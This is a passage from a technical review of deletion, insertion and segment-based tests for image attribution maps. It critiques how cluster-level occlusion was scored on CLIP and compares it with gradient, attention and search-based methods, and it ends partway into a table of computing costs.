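The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. For a single image, AOPC equals the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so a high AOPC corresponds to a low deletion AUC. Samek and colleagues also removed squares in random order as a baseline. On one of their three datasets, maps made from simple gradients did worse than this baseline.

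In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues went back to removing pixels, a fixed number per step until none were left, and added the insertion test. Their deletion test sets the removed pixels to a constant value, while their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for deletion and insertion for a practical reason. If an oval region appears on a plain canvas, a classifier may mistake its outline for a balloon, and a blurred canvas avoids such sharp edges. Blurring works poorly for deletion, however, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They also mention that the blurred canvas raises every method's insertion score, so the score partly reflects the canvas. The discussion of removal operators covers other effects that replacements can have on a model's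 output.

### The protocol of the CCI study

Agarwal and colleagues rank pixels by their value in the enlarged 224 by 224 map and change about 0.5 per cent of them at each of 100 steps, or about half the image in total. In deletion they replace the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, and in insertion they reveal them on a blank canvas. Each step changes about 251 pixels, nearly the area of one patch (256 pixels).

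At each step they measure accuracy over the dataset instead of the probability of a class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which CLIP ranks the correct answer first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks it in the first five. For the image and text retrieval tests on MS COCO, they measure retrieval performance. They report the area under each curve.

The paper does not state how it scales the horizontal axis, but the deletion score is most likely the mean accuracy over the 100 steps. One baseline method has a top-5 deletion score of 0.66. If the axis showed the share of the image removed, from 0 to 0.5, the area under the curve could not exceed 0.5 even if CLIP never made a mistake.

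For a single image, top-1 accuracy is either 1 or 0. If CLIP labels the image correctly until step 20 and wrongly afterwards, the image contributes about 0.20 to the deletion score. A fall in the correct class's probability from 95 to 40 per cent does not change the score as long as no other class overtakes it. An image that CLIP gets wrong from the start usually contributes zero, whatever the map. Such images lower every method's deletion score, which makes the methods look better regardless of the quality of their maps.

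Accuracy depends on the image's similarity to every class name, whereas CCI builds its map from the image's similarity to one text. If hiding the sky lowered all these similarities equally, a deletion test could remove the sky first without reducing accuracy. CCI would then get a worse score even though its map correctly showed the similarity drops.

The test stops halfway, so it also doesn't measure how a map orders the lower-ranked half of the image. Two maps that order the higher-ranked half identically receive the same score even if one ranks the rest at random.

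### Ties inside a cluster

A CCI map with seven clusters contains only about seven distinct scores. An average cluster covers 28 patches, or 14 per cent of the image, and takes about 29 steps to remove, so the full 100 steps remove three and a half average clusters. CCI determines which cluster goes first but not the order of the pixels within it, which depends on how the map is enlarged or how the program breaks ties.

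Samek and colleagues' definition excludes this situation because it requires each location in the list to score strictly higher than the next. A gradient map on the same 14 by 14 grid usually has 196 different values, so it meets that condition. Enlargement and tie-breaking then matter only within a patch, which is about one step of the test.

Agarwal and colleagues do not say how they enlarge the map or break ties. If the program copies each patch's value to all its pixels, the entire cluster is tied. With some sorting routines, the program would then remove the cluster row by row from the top of the picture. If it picks tied pixels at random, the noise spreads over the whole cluster from the first step. Halfway through, speckles would cover every part of the object, whereas removing one patch at a time would leave half the object intact. Random tie-breaking could therefore make the deletion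 curve steeper for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the map.

Bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge a map, blends the values of neighbouring patches. Pixels deep inside a compact cluster keep its full weight, but those near the border are blended with the lower weights around them, so the test removes the cluster from the inside outwards. Interpolation can also change the order between clusters. Suppose a patch with a weight of 0.5 is surrounded by patches with a weight of 0.1. Its centre stays at 0.5, but the middle of each side falls to 0.3 and each corner to 0.2. The test would then remove pixels inside another cluster with a weight of 0.35 before the edges of the top-ranked patch. Interpolation affects scattered clusters more than compact ones because they have more border.

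These details can greatly change one image's contribution to the score, even when its CCI map stays the same. For example, CLIP might recognise a bird by its head, which takes up 4 of the 28 patches in the top cluster. If the head disappears first, CLIP stops predicting the label after about 4 steps and the image contributes 0.04, compared with about 0.28 if the head disappears last.

Over thousands of images, these differences partly cancel out, but only if the order of patches within each cluster is unrelated to the image content. An inside-out order is related to it, because the middle of a cluster is often the middle of an object. A tester can measure the influence of ties by repeating the test with several random orders within each cluster and reporting the range of scores, or avoid the problem by recording the output only after each complete cluster.

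### Large and small clusters

Even when ties cause no problems, CCI's ranking does not always give the best deletion score. Suppose cluster A has 60 patches and a similarity drop of 0.06, while cluster B has 10 patches and a drop of 0.04. CCI ranks A first. Assume that the similarity starts at 0.30, the effects are additive, and each cluster's effect is spread evenly over its patches.

If the tester removes A first, the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.24 over 60 patches and then to 0.20 over the remaining 10. Its mean is

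$$\frac{60 \times 0.27 + 10 \times 0.22}{70} = 0.263$$

If she removes B first, the similarity falls to 0.26 after only 10 patches and then to 0.20 over the next 60:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.28 + 60 \times 0.23}{70} = 0.237$$

A lower deletion score counts as better, so the test prefers the order B, A, although hiding all of A has the larger effect. Writing n_A and n_B for the numbers of patches and Δ_A and Δ_B for the drops, the difference between the two means is

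$$\frac{n_A\,\Delta_B - n_B\,\Delta_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

This is negative, which favours deleting A first, only if Δ_A/n_A is greater than Δ_B/n_B. Under these assumptions, the best deletion order ranks clusters by their drop per patch. In the example, the drop per patch is 0.001 for A and 0.004 for B, so B should come first. Insertion also favours B first, because revealing only 10 patches raises the similarity by 0.04.

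The result doesn't make CCI's map wrong, since giving A the higher weight correctly shows which group matters more as a whole. Pixel-wise deletion measures how quickly the output falls per pixel removed, so it suits a map that ranks patches by their individual importance and gives B's patches the higher value. CCI could be scored on that basis by dividing each cluster's weight by its number of patches before ranking. Agarwal and colleagues do not report such a variant. It might improve CCI's scores, though the simple rule isn't exact for real images because their clusters interact.

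### Whole segments as the unit of the test

The test itself can also remove pixels in groups. The tester divides the image into segments, averages the attribution map within each one, and removes whole segments in order of their average. This works for a map from any method, including a gradient map with a different value at every pixel.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, turned this idea into a score whose name stands for "iterative removal of features". They divide an image into superpixels with SLIC and compute the mean importance of each segment. Then they replace the segments, from the most to the least important, with the mean colour of the dataset. After each replacement they run the classifier and divide its score for the class by the score for the intact image. If x_n^(l) is image *n* with its *l* highest-ranked segments replaced and F_y is the score for class *y*, the result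 over N images is

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\left(\frac{F_y(x_n^{(l)})}{F_y(x_n^{(0)})}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

AOC (area over the curve) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so a higher IROF score is better. Dividing by the starting score makes results depend less on how confident the classifier was about a particular image. The curve may rise above 1 if a removed segment contained evidence against the class.

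The main argument for segments is that a single pixel has too little influence for a fair comparison of methods, which is why *Relational Local Explanations* (2022) adopted IROF. The same argument supports hiding patches in groups. Segments also reduce the number of model runs. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses about 100 segments, so removing one at a time takes about 100 runs per image.

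Rieger and Hansen checked whether their test, IROF, could distinguish an informative map from a random one. For forty images, they removed the 10 per cent of segments ranked highest by a simple gradient map and compared the effect with that of removing segments at random. They repeated the comparison with single pixels and with the squares of Samek and colleagues. The p-value for the difference was 0.0000036 with IROF, 0.0087 with the squares and 0.043 with single pixels replaced with the mean colour.

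Using black instead of the mean colour, however, gave p-values of 0.12 for IROF and 0.062 for single pixels. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper says all methods were. The advantage of segments over pixels in this experiment thus depended on the replacement colour.

A sensitive test can still give good scores to maps that contain no information about the model. Rieger and Hansen included such a map, made with an edge detector that uses only the image. On a skin disease classifier, it scored 30.3, compared with 19.2 for a random order and 25.7 for the gradient map. Edges often mark the lesion, and covering the lesion changes the classifier's output whether or not the map describes how the classifier works. A test of faithfulness therefore needs an edge map or a similar baseline as well as a random order. The tables in the CCI study include neither baseline.

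#### Counting clusters or counting patches

IROF plots the score against the number of segments removed, regardless of their size. This makes little difference with SLIC, whose segments are similar in size, but it matters if the tester uses clusters as segments. In the example of A and B, the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.24 to 0.20 when A is removed first, and from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.20 when B is removed first. The table gives the mean similarity in each case; lower is better.

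| Order of removal | Axis counts patches | Axis counts clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.263 | 0.245 |
| B, then A | 0.237 | 0.255 |

Counting clusters reverses the result and favours CCI's order, even though the clusters, their drops and the model are the same in both columns. A tester who uses clusters of unequal size has to decide whether the score should reflect the effect per cluster or per area, and rank the clusters accordingly.

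CCI has a further advantage if the segments are its own clusters. Its map is constant within each cluster, so averaging over the clusters leaves it unchanged, while a gradient map loses all its detail within them. Superpixels or clusters from a different model give a fairer comparison. Where a superpixel crosses the boundary between two clusters, CCI's value for it is a weighted average of the two cluster weights, which also breaks many of the ties.

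Rieger and Hansen's formula for mean importance uses absolute values, so a segment with strong evidence against the class ranks as high as one with equally strong evidence for it. In a CCI map for "park bench", a squirrel with a large negative weight could be among the first segments removed, even though removing it would raise the score. For signed maps, it is better to average the signed values.

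#### Rank correlation with measured drops

A tester can also hide each segment on its own, measure the drop, and compare the ranking of these drops with the ranking that the map predicts. With K segments and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - q_k)^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where r_k is the rank of segment *k* in the map and q_k its rank by measured drop. The value is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. With seven segments, exchanging two neighbouring ranks reduces it from 1 to 0.96.

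Each altered image is missing only one segment, so it stays closer to the original than the images in the later steps of deletion. The correlation also uses every segment, including the low-ranked ones that a test over half the image leaves out. However, it does not measure the effect of removing several segments together.

The tester must either average or sum a map's values within each segment. Suppose a gradient map gives the correct contribution of every patch in the example, 0.001 in A and 0.004 in B. The averages rank B first, but the measured drops rank A first, so a correct map would score poorly on the correlation. The sums, 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, give the right order. Averaging is appropriate for a CCI map because each patch already has the weight of the whole cluster.

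#### Differences inside a segment

However the tester uses segments, the score ignores how attribution is distributed within each one. If a segment contains a bird's head and neck, a map that marks only the eye and a map that marks only the neck get the same score as long as their averages are equal, though pixel-wise deletion could distinguish them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* points out that a method that finds the few pixels with the greatest effect on the network may do very well on pixel-wise deletion and badly on IROF, while one that identifies the right regions may do the opposite.

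The result may also depend on how the tester divides the image. Rieger and Hansen got similar results in preliminary experiments with another segmentation algorithm, so they suspect that the choice of algorithm matters little, but they call for a more thorough study.

### Scores for generated answers

A generative model may word its answer differently after each deletion step, leaving no single output to follow. Testers can instead keep the original response fixed, as Yuan and colleagues do, and track its probability.

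Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, define such a score for a single word or word piece T_t:

$$s_t(I) = \log P(T_t \mid T_{<t}, I)$$

T_t and the text before it, T_<t, stay fixed while the image I varies. This shows how much the image contributes to one word, given what the model has already written. The earlier text can keep a word probable even after the relevant image region is removed, as in the example of the police officer's badge.

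Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, score the whole response instead. They compute ℓ(I), the mean log-probability of its tokens, and place it on a scale between a blank image and the original one:

$$\tilde{\ell}(I) = 100 \times \frac{\ell(I) - \ell(I_{\text{blank}})}{\ell(I_{\text{full}}) - \ell(I_{\text{blank}})}$$

If ℓ is −0.4 for the full image, −2.4 for the blank one and −1.0 after some deletion, the normalised value is 70. Normalising removes the part of the probability that the response would have without any image. The value becomes unstable if the two reference values are almost equal, which happens when the image hardly affects the probability of the response. Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect of a region that matters for only one word in a long response.

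Gong and colleagues report the value after changing 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels, rather than the area under the curve. They tested seven attribution methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Which method scores better can depend on the percentage of pixels changed. On the OpenPSG dataset, raw attention weights had a better (lower) deletion score at 5 per cent than attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers (85.1 against 87.8). At 30 per cent, rollout was clearly better, with 59.3 against 68.7 for raw attention.

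Insertion scores at small budgets can also reveal little about the quality of an attribution map, because the model may be unable to use such a small fragment of the image. For image captions from COCO, revealing 5 per cent of the pixels gave all seven methods an insertion value between −0.12 and 0.06 on the scale of 0 to 100. On OpenPSG, every method had a negative value at that budget, so a few visible pixels made the response less probable than a blank picture did.

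A budget of 5 per cent is a problem for cluster-level occlusion because it covers only about 10 of 196 patches, well short of an average cluster when K is 7. The result depends almost entirely on the order of tied pixels within the top cluster. A budget of 15 per cent covers about one average cluster and 30 per cent about two, so the results at these budgets depend more on CCI's ranking.

Some studies combine the two scores, as Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) do in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, where they define faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They apply it to image, audio and 3D classifiers, but the same subtraction can be used for a generated answer. A single number makes ranking easier but hides the reasons for the ranking. For example, insertion and deletion scores of 0.60 and 0.20 give the same difference as 0.50 and 0.10, although one map may be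 sharper than the other.

### Figures from different protocols

The protocols differ in almost every setting that affects the size of the result. The last column gives the share of the image that the tester removes or reveals.

| Protocol | Unit | Replacement or canvas | Output tracked | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues, deletion | Squares of 9 × 9 pixels | Uniform noise | Class score | 15.7% |
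| Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion | Pixels | Constant value | Class probability | 100% |
| Petsiuk and colleagues, insertion | Pixels | Blurred image | Class probability | 100% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, deletion | Pixels | Random noise | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy | About 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, insertion | Pixels | Blank canvas | Top-1 and top-5 accuracy | About 50% |
| Rieger and Hansen | Segments | Mean colour | Class score divided by its starting value | 100% |
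| Gong and colleagues, insertion | Pixels | Blank canvas | Normalised log-probability | 5%, 15% and 30% |

A deletion score can double depending on how much of the image the test removes, even when the attribution map and the model's responses are the same. Suppose the curve falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0 over the first half of the image and then stays at 0. Its mean is 0.4 if the test stops halfway and 0.2 if it continues to the end.

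Other tasks need a different output. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar a detector's output for the altered image remains to the detection the map is meant to explain. A deletion AUC of 0.2 on that scale has no fixed relation to a class probability or an accuracy of 0.2.

Comparisons between models are risky even within one protocol. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four attribution methods on two classifiers, ResNet50 and the less accurate VGG16. Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50 and attribute this to its better classification, but the pattern holds only for insertion. The deletion scores are probably lower on VGG16 because it gives the predicted class a lower initial probability, so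 its curve starts closer to zero. Normalising by the starting value, as Rieger and Hansen do, removes this effect but not differences in how well two models cope with missing pixels.

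## How cluster-level occlusion compares with other attribution methods

Protocols differ so much that a fair comparison needs to test all methods under the same one. Agarwal and colleagues ran their deletion and insertion tests on CCI and nine other maps, one of them a variant of another. CCI scored best in all sixteen columns of their two tables. However, CCI measures the effect of hiding a region, while most of the other methods estimate that effect or compute something else, which affects how much we can conclude from the scores.

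### How the rivals compute their maps

Attention rollout uses only attention weights. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A, mixes this equally with the identity matrix I to represent what each token keeps of itself, and multiplies the results across the L layers:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

The rollout map is the CLS token's row of R. The text does not affect it, so a picture of a dog with a ball has the same map for "dog" and "ball".

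Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps A_c of a late layer, one for each channel *c*. It computes the gradient of the output F with respect to each feature map, averages that gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, and adds up the weighted maps, keeping only positive values:

$$M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \omega_c A_c\Big), \qquad \omega_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{c,i}}$$

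The averaging discards information about place. A channel that affects the output at only one position gets the same weight everywhere.

GAME, short for Generic Attention-model Explainability, combines gradients with attention rollout. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, drops the negative products and averages over the heads. It then accumulates the results across layers, much as rollout does, so that paths that do not support the chosen text count for less.

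MaskCLIP scores each patch by its similarity to the text. It skips the mixing of tokens in the last attention layer and maps each patch's own value vector into the space that images and texts share. In the paper that Agarwal and colleagues cite for it, MaskCLIP extracts dense labels from CLIP, which doesn't match their description of it as a method that masks tokens.

M2IB adds noise to the model's internal features. For each image-text pair, it searches for the noise pattern that removes as much information about the image as possible while preserving the match with the text. Regions that the search leaves free of noise get high scores.

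Grad-ECLIP, the strongest rival overall, combines a gradient with a softened form of attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, explain the method and adapt it to language models; Chan is also one of its developers. Let **o** be the output of an attention layer at the CLS position and **v**_i the value vector of patch *i*. The score of the patch is

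$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where s is the image-text similarity. The factor λ_i measures how well the patch matches what the CLS token attends to, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ordinary softmax weight α_i would concentrate the map on a few patches.

With α_i in place of λ_i, the sum inside the brackets has a simple meaning. Suppose a tester blocks attention to patch *i* in that one layer and leaves the other weights as they are. The output **o** then loses α_i **v**_i, and to a first approximation the similarity falls by

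$$\Delta s_i \approx \alpha_i \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}$$

Grad-ECLIP therefore uses a derivative to estimate roughly what CCI measures by occlusion. It estimates the effect of each patch separately and assumes that the similarity responds linearly. If hiding sixty water patches together has much more than sixty times the effect of hiding one, adding up the estimates will understate the combined effect.

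### The scores in the CCI study

The table compares CCI with the best competing method in each test. CLIPSurgery, which appears twice, compares patch features with the text, as MaskCLIP does. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Test | Deletion: CCI | Deletion: best rival | Insertion: CCI | Insertion: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1, correct label | 0.1809 | 0.2464 (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.4175 | 0.3838 (Grad-ECLIP) |
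| ImageNet top-5, correct label | 0.3276 | 0.4272 (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.6518 | 0.6021 (CLIPSurgery) |
| ImageNet top-1, predicted label | 0.1789 | 0.2543 (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.3893 | 0.3727 (CLIPSurgery) |
| COCO image retrieval, top-1 | 0.0650 | 0.1246 (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.1812 | 0.1576 (Grad-ECLIP) |
| COCO image retrieval, top-5 | 0.1056 | 0.2670 (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.3513 | 0.3203 (Grad-ECLIP) |
| COCO text retrieval, top-1 | 0.0677 | 0.1516 (MaskCLIP) | 0.2224 | 0.2097 (GAME) |
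| COCO text retrieval, top-5 | 0.1184 | 0.2933 (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.3943 | 0.3761 (Grad-ECLIP) |

CCI's gain over Grad-ECLIP is larger on deletion than on insertion. If the score is the mean accuracy over the 100 steps, then on ImageNet with the correct label, CLIP answers correctly at about 6.6 fewer deletion steps with CCI's ordering than with Grad-ECLIP's, and at 3.4 more insertion steps. For image retrieval at top-5, the same calculation gives 16 fewer steps on deletion and 3 more on insertion. The claim of "more than a twofold improvement" on COCO deletion holds for three of the four columns, but the ratio for image retrieval at top-1 is 1.9.

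The imbalance may come from the order in which the program takes tied pixels. A random order would help CCI on deletion, because it scatters noise over the whole top cluster from the start. On insertion, it would leave only isolated specks of the object on a blank canvas, which should be hard to recognise. Ties could therefore produce a large gain on deletion and a small gain, or even a loss, on insertion.

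The scores also depend on which label the map explains. A map for the correct label shows what supports the right answer, even for an image that CLIP gets wrong. In the picture of a park bench with a squirrel on it, insertion with such a map would ideally reveal the bench first, and CLIP might then answer "park bench" although it answers "squirrel" for the complete picture. This raises the insertion score without explaining CLIP's mistake. With maps for the predicted label, CCI's lead in top-1 insertion halves, from 0.034 to 0.017. Its lead in deletion grows slightly, from 0.066 to 0.075, so the deletion result doesn't depend on giving the method the correct label.

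Rollout and raw attention have the worst deletion scores on ImageNet, 0.4082 and 0.3831 at top-1. Neither method takes the text into account, so their poor scores are modest evidence that the test is sensitive to something about how the model matches images with text.

Agarwal and colleagues also compare the methods' maps on example images. In one, CCI covers an entire slug while the other methods mark scattered parts of it. In another, CCI picks out the digits on a clock face. They consider the coherence of the maps a strength, and for a human reader it is. But CCI gives every patch in a cluster the same value, so its map cannot be scattered within a cluster, even if the model relies on a single patch there. The smoothness comes from the clustering and is not evidence of faithfulness.

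### Missing rivals and missing controls

Agarwal and colleagues list RISE among their baselines, but neither table includes it. The tables also omit ViT-CX and Transformer Input Sampling, the two closest forerunners of CCI. These three omitted methods score regions by running the model on partly hidden images. The methods compared with CCI in the tables compute scores from attention weights, gradients or patch features, except M2IB, which optimises a noise pattern. The study therefore shows that CCI beats other kinds of methods, but not whether it beats other methods that hide parts of the image.

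It also leaves open which part of CCI produces the gain. Unlike Grad-ECLIP, CCI scores groups of patches instead of single patches and measures effects instead of estimating them. Two experiments would separate these differences. One would average a Grad-ECLIP map within CCI's clusters, which would give the gradient method the same grouping. The other would hide single patches by blocking attention, which would keep the measurement and remove the grouping. If the averaged Grad-ECLIP map scored as well as CCI, the grouping would explain the gain, and measuring effects would add computation without improving the score.

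The closest check to a control for clustering is in the supplement to the CVPR version, which tests whether deletion scores stay stable from K = 3 to K = 10 and finds that they do. It doesn't test K = 196, where each patch is its own cluster, or replace the clusters with other groups of about 28 patches, such as square blocks. Testing blocks would show whether similarity between patches matters or whether any large group would work as well.

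### The circularity argument

The main objection to CCI's lead is that the test favours methods of its kind. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. CCI ranks regions by how much the model's output drops when it hides them.
2. The deletion test gives the best score to the ranking whose top regions cause the largest drop when hidden.
3. CCI has therefore already performed a version of the test before the test begins, while a gradient or attention method has to predict the result.
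4. A better score is then what one would expect whether or not hiding regions is a good way to find out what a model uses.
5. So CCI's lead is weak evidence that its maps describe the model better in any sense beyond the test.

Under one assumption, the third step becomes a matter of arithmetic. Suppose all regions have the same size and their effects simply add up, so that hiding a set S lowers the output by the sum of the single drops:

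$$F(x \setminus S) = F(x) - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i$$

Hiding the *k* regions with the largest drops gives the lowest possible output after *k* steps. Ranking regions by their measured drops achieves this for every *k*, so no other order can have a lower deletion AUC, whatever kind of model produced the outputs.

Huang and Chan make the same point about text models. Value Zeroing, one of the methods they test, zeroes one token's representation at a time and records how the output changes. They say that in theory no other method should do better on deletion and insertion tests that track the prediction's probability, because Value Zeroing measures the causal effect directly. They add that this may hold less strongly in their own version of the test, which counts how often the prediction changes to another answer.

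In their tests on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Value Zeroing ranks first of nine methods on deletion but third on insertion, averaged over three classification datasets. On Mistral-7B it ranks second on deletion and sixth on insertion. It does worst on BoolQ, where the model reads a passage and answers a yes/no question. Its deletion score there with Llama is 0.249, compared with 0.229 for random scores and 0.296 for DeepLIFT, a method that propagates contributions backwards through the network. Higher is better in this version of the deletion score, which counts flips. A passage may support its answer in several places, in which case zeroing one word changes little and the measured drops carry little information. Measured drops guarantee a good score only when the effects of separate words add up, which they probably did not here.

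A more direct way to exploit the test is to train on it. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, fine-tune an image classifier so that existing explanation methods get better scores on it. The explanation method keeps its formula, and the training changes the model. The obstacle is that a test which switches pixels fully on or off gives no usable gradient. Yoshikawa and Iwata therefore blend the original pixel with its replacement through a smooth step,

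$$r(\phi;s) = \sigma\big(T(\phi - t_s)\big)$$

where φ is the pixel's attribution, t_s the threshold for being among the *s* highest, σ the sigmoid function and T a factor that sets how sharp the step is. The two smoothed scores then join the usual classification loss as extra terms.

On a ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM, this training improved both scores for 57.8 per cent of 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 34.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed comparable. Yoshikawa and Iwata argue that the training did not merely overfit the two scores, because it also improved a third measure, the correlation between the summed attributions of four randomly hidden image squares and the resulting loss of confidence. But this measure also hides parts of the image, so it shares the main assumption of the first two. Retraining also changes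 the classifier, so a map that is faithful to the new one does not explain the original.

CCI has no trainable parts and does not use the deletion score. Its advantage comes from measuring the effects of single clusters, which is a much weaker form of circularity than optimising the score itself.

### Replies to the objection

CCI hides one cluster at a time by blocking attention and measures a single cosine similarity, whereas the test removes pixels cumulatively with noise and measures accuracy. An error peculiar to blocked attention would therefore tend to lower CCI's score. The comparison shows that single-cluster effects under one kind of removal predict combined effects under another kind better than gradients do. This finding is narrower than the claim that CCI is more faithful in general.

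Other studies confirm that measuring drops in the model's output doesn't ensure a good deletion score. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, from a CVPR 2026 workshop, compares eleven methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, using 5,000 ImageNet images. One is plain occlusion with a sliding 10-by-10-pixel square. The table gives occlusion's deletion and insertion scores, with its rank among the eleven methods in brackets.

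| Model | Occlusion: deletion | Best deletion score | Occlusion: insertion | Best insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.073 (7th) | 0.038 | 0.248 (9th) | 0.630 |
| Vision transformer | 0.192 (11th) | 0.068 | 0.354 (7th) | 0.525 |
| CLIP | 0.145 (10th) | 0.062 | 0.289 (7th) | 0.397 |

On the vision transformer, plain occlusion does worse on deletion than both a simple gradient map (0.163) and a method that integrates gradients along random directions (0.169). Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the standard error of the mean is only 0.002 if the benchmark's reported spread of 0.14 is the standard deviation over 5,000 images.

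The size of the square is a more likely cause. The CLIP model in the benchmark uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a square of 10 by 10 covers about a tenth of one patch. Hiding so little may hardly change the output, and the drops in output would rank the squares poorly. This supports hiding larger groups. However, the benchmark removed the text encoder and computed attributions for the image encoder alone, so its CLIP figures do not cover the match between image and text that CCI explains.

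In the same benchmark, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all eleven methods on ResNet-50 but the worst deletion score, as one would expect from its broad maps. CCI leads on both tests, which counts for more than leading on one because broad maps alone cannot explain that result.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, also include occlusion as a baseline and report better scores for their own method. They train a second network to produce a mask for each image, together with a ResNet-18 classifier that receives the image both with and without the mask. On 500 ImageNet images, the learned masks have a deletion score of 16.01 per cent, against 18.66 for occlusion, and an insertion score of 57.46, against 57.20. The insertion difference is too small to mean much with so few images.

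The shape of the curves is more informative than the areas. The occlusion map produces steeper curves at first, and the learned mask overtakes it only after about 20 per cent of the pixels have been removed. This would be expected if single drops identify the most important regions well but are worse at predicting what happens once those regions are gone. The learned mask also has an advantage because Formby and colleagues fill removed areas in the test with the same kind of noise they used behind the masks when training the classifier. A method can therefore resemble the test in its removal operator as well as its ranking.

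A more basic reply is that the method does resemble the test, but that this is not a fault. If a map is faithful when its scores predict the effects of interventions, then the direct way to make a faithful map is to intervene and record the effects. For example, to find out whether CLIP's answer depends on the water around a bird, it makes sense to hide the water and see whether the answer changes. A gradient estimate is a substitute for that experiment, and its only advantage is that it takes less compute.

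Treating CCI's scores as measurements defends the CCI map but makes the benchmark less valuable. The experiment is then what justifies the scores, and beating Grad-ECLIP on deletion shows that two experiments agree but is little evidence that hiding a region is the right experiment. If blocked attention and pixel noise both push CLIP into the same unusual state, the map and the deletion score will share the error and still agree. An independent test would need a case where the tester knows the answer without hiding anything, such as a model trained to rely on a particular mark in the image.

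### Eagle and GLIMPSE on generative models

Agarwal and colleagues tested CCI only on contrastive models. For generative models, the nearest counterpart is Eagle, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, designed to explain any chosen words in a model's answer. It divides the image into superpixels and needs only the model's output probabilities. For a single word *y* and a set S of superpixels out of the full set V, it computes

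$$\mathcal{F}(S) = p(y \mid S) + \big(1 - p(y \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

The first term is high if S alone is enough to make the word probable, and the second is high if the word becomes improbable without S. The prompt and the earlier words of the answer stay fixed in both. Eagle starts with no superpixels and adds the one that raises this value most. It then retests each remaining superpixel together with those already chosen, and repeats this until all are ranked. Unlike CCI, it remeasures the effects after each choice, so it can detect that a region matters only together with another.

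The circularity is much stronger here than in CCI. Let I_r be the probability of the word when only the first *r* of N superpixels are visible, and D_r its probability when those *r* are hidden. These are the heights of the insertion and deletion curves. Eagle looks for the order that maximises the sum of F over all steps, and this sum is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathcal{F}(S_r) = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \big(I_r + 1 - D_r\big) = N\,\big(1 + \text{Insertion AUC} - \text{Deletion AUC}\big)$$

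with each area taken as the mean height of its curve. If the test uses the same superpixels, the same filling and the same probability, the best order for Eagle is by definition the one with the largest difference between the two scores. The search is greedy and need not find that order, but it aims directly at it.

Eagle accordingly scores well on both tests. For image captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reaches 0.701 on insertion and 0.460 on deletion. The better rival on each test, gradient-based in both cases, reaches 0.561 and 0.507. Chen and colleagues report average gains on captions of 20.0 per cent on insertion and 13.4 per cent on deletion. Eagle therefore gains more on insertion than on deletion, the reverse of CCI, which suggests that CCI's imbalance is not shared by all methods that hide regions.

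The gaps are much smaller on questions from the MMVP benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5, Eagle's insertion score is 0.796 against 0.776, and its deletion score is 0.747 against 0.770. Even the best deletion order leaves the answer's average probability high, probably because many of the answer's words can be predicted from the question and the earlier words. When Chen and colleagues restrict the test to image-sensitive words, the gap in deletion scores widens, with 0.503 for Eagle against 0.578.

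Another test checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the object that a word names. Eagle beats TAM, an activation-based method, by 36 per cent when boxes mark the objects and by 43 per cent when exact outlines do. These results are useful because they are independent of Eagle's objective, but they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

GLIMPSE explains a complete response without a search. It combines attention weights with their gradients across layers and across the words of the answer, so it is closer to GAME than to occlusion. The GLIMPSE paper compares the method's maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions, which again tests plausibility. Eagle's published comparisons do not include GLIMPSE, so there is no common protocol for ranking the two.

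### Computing cost

Gradient methods remain attractive because they need few runs of the model. The table lists the number of runs each method needs for one image and one text. CCI uses K = 7 and full runs of the encoder, and the last row is based on 64 superpixels.

| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout, MaskCLIP | 1 | 0 |
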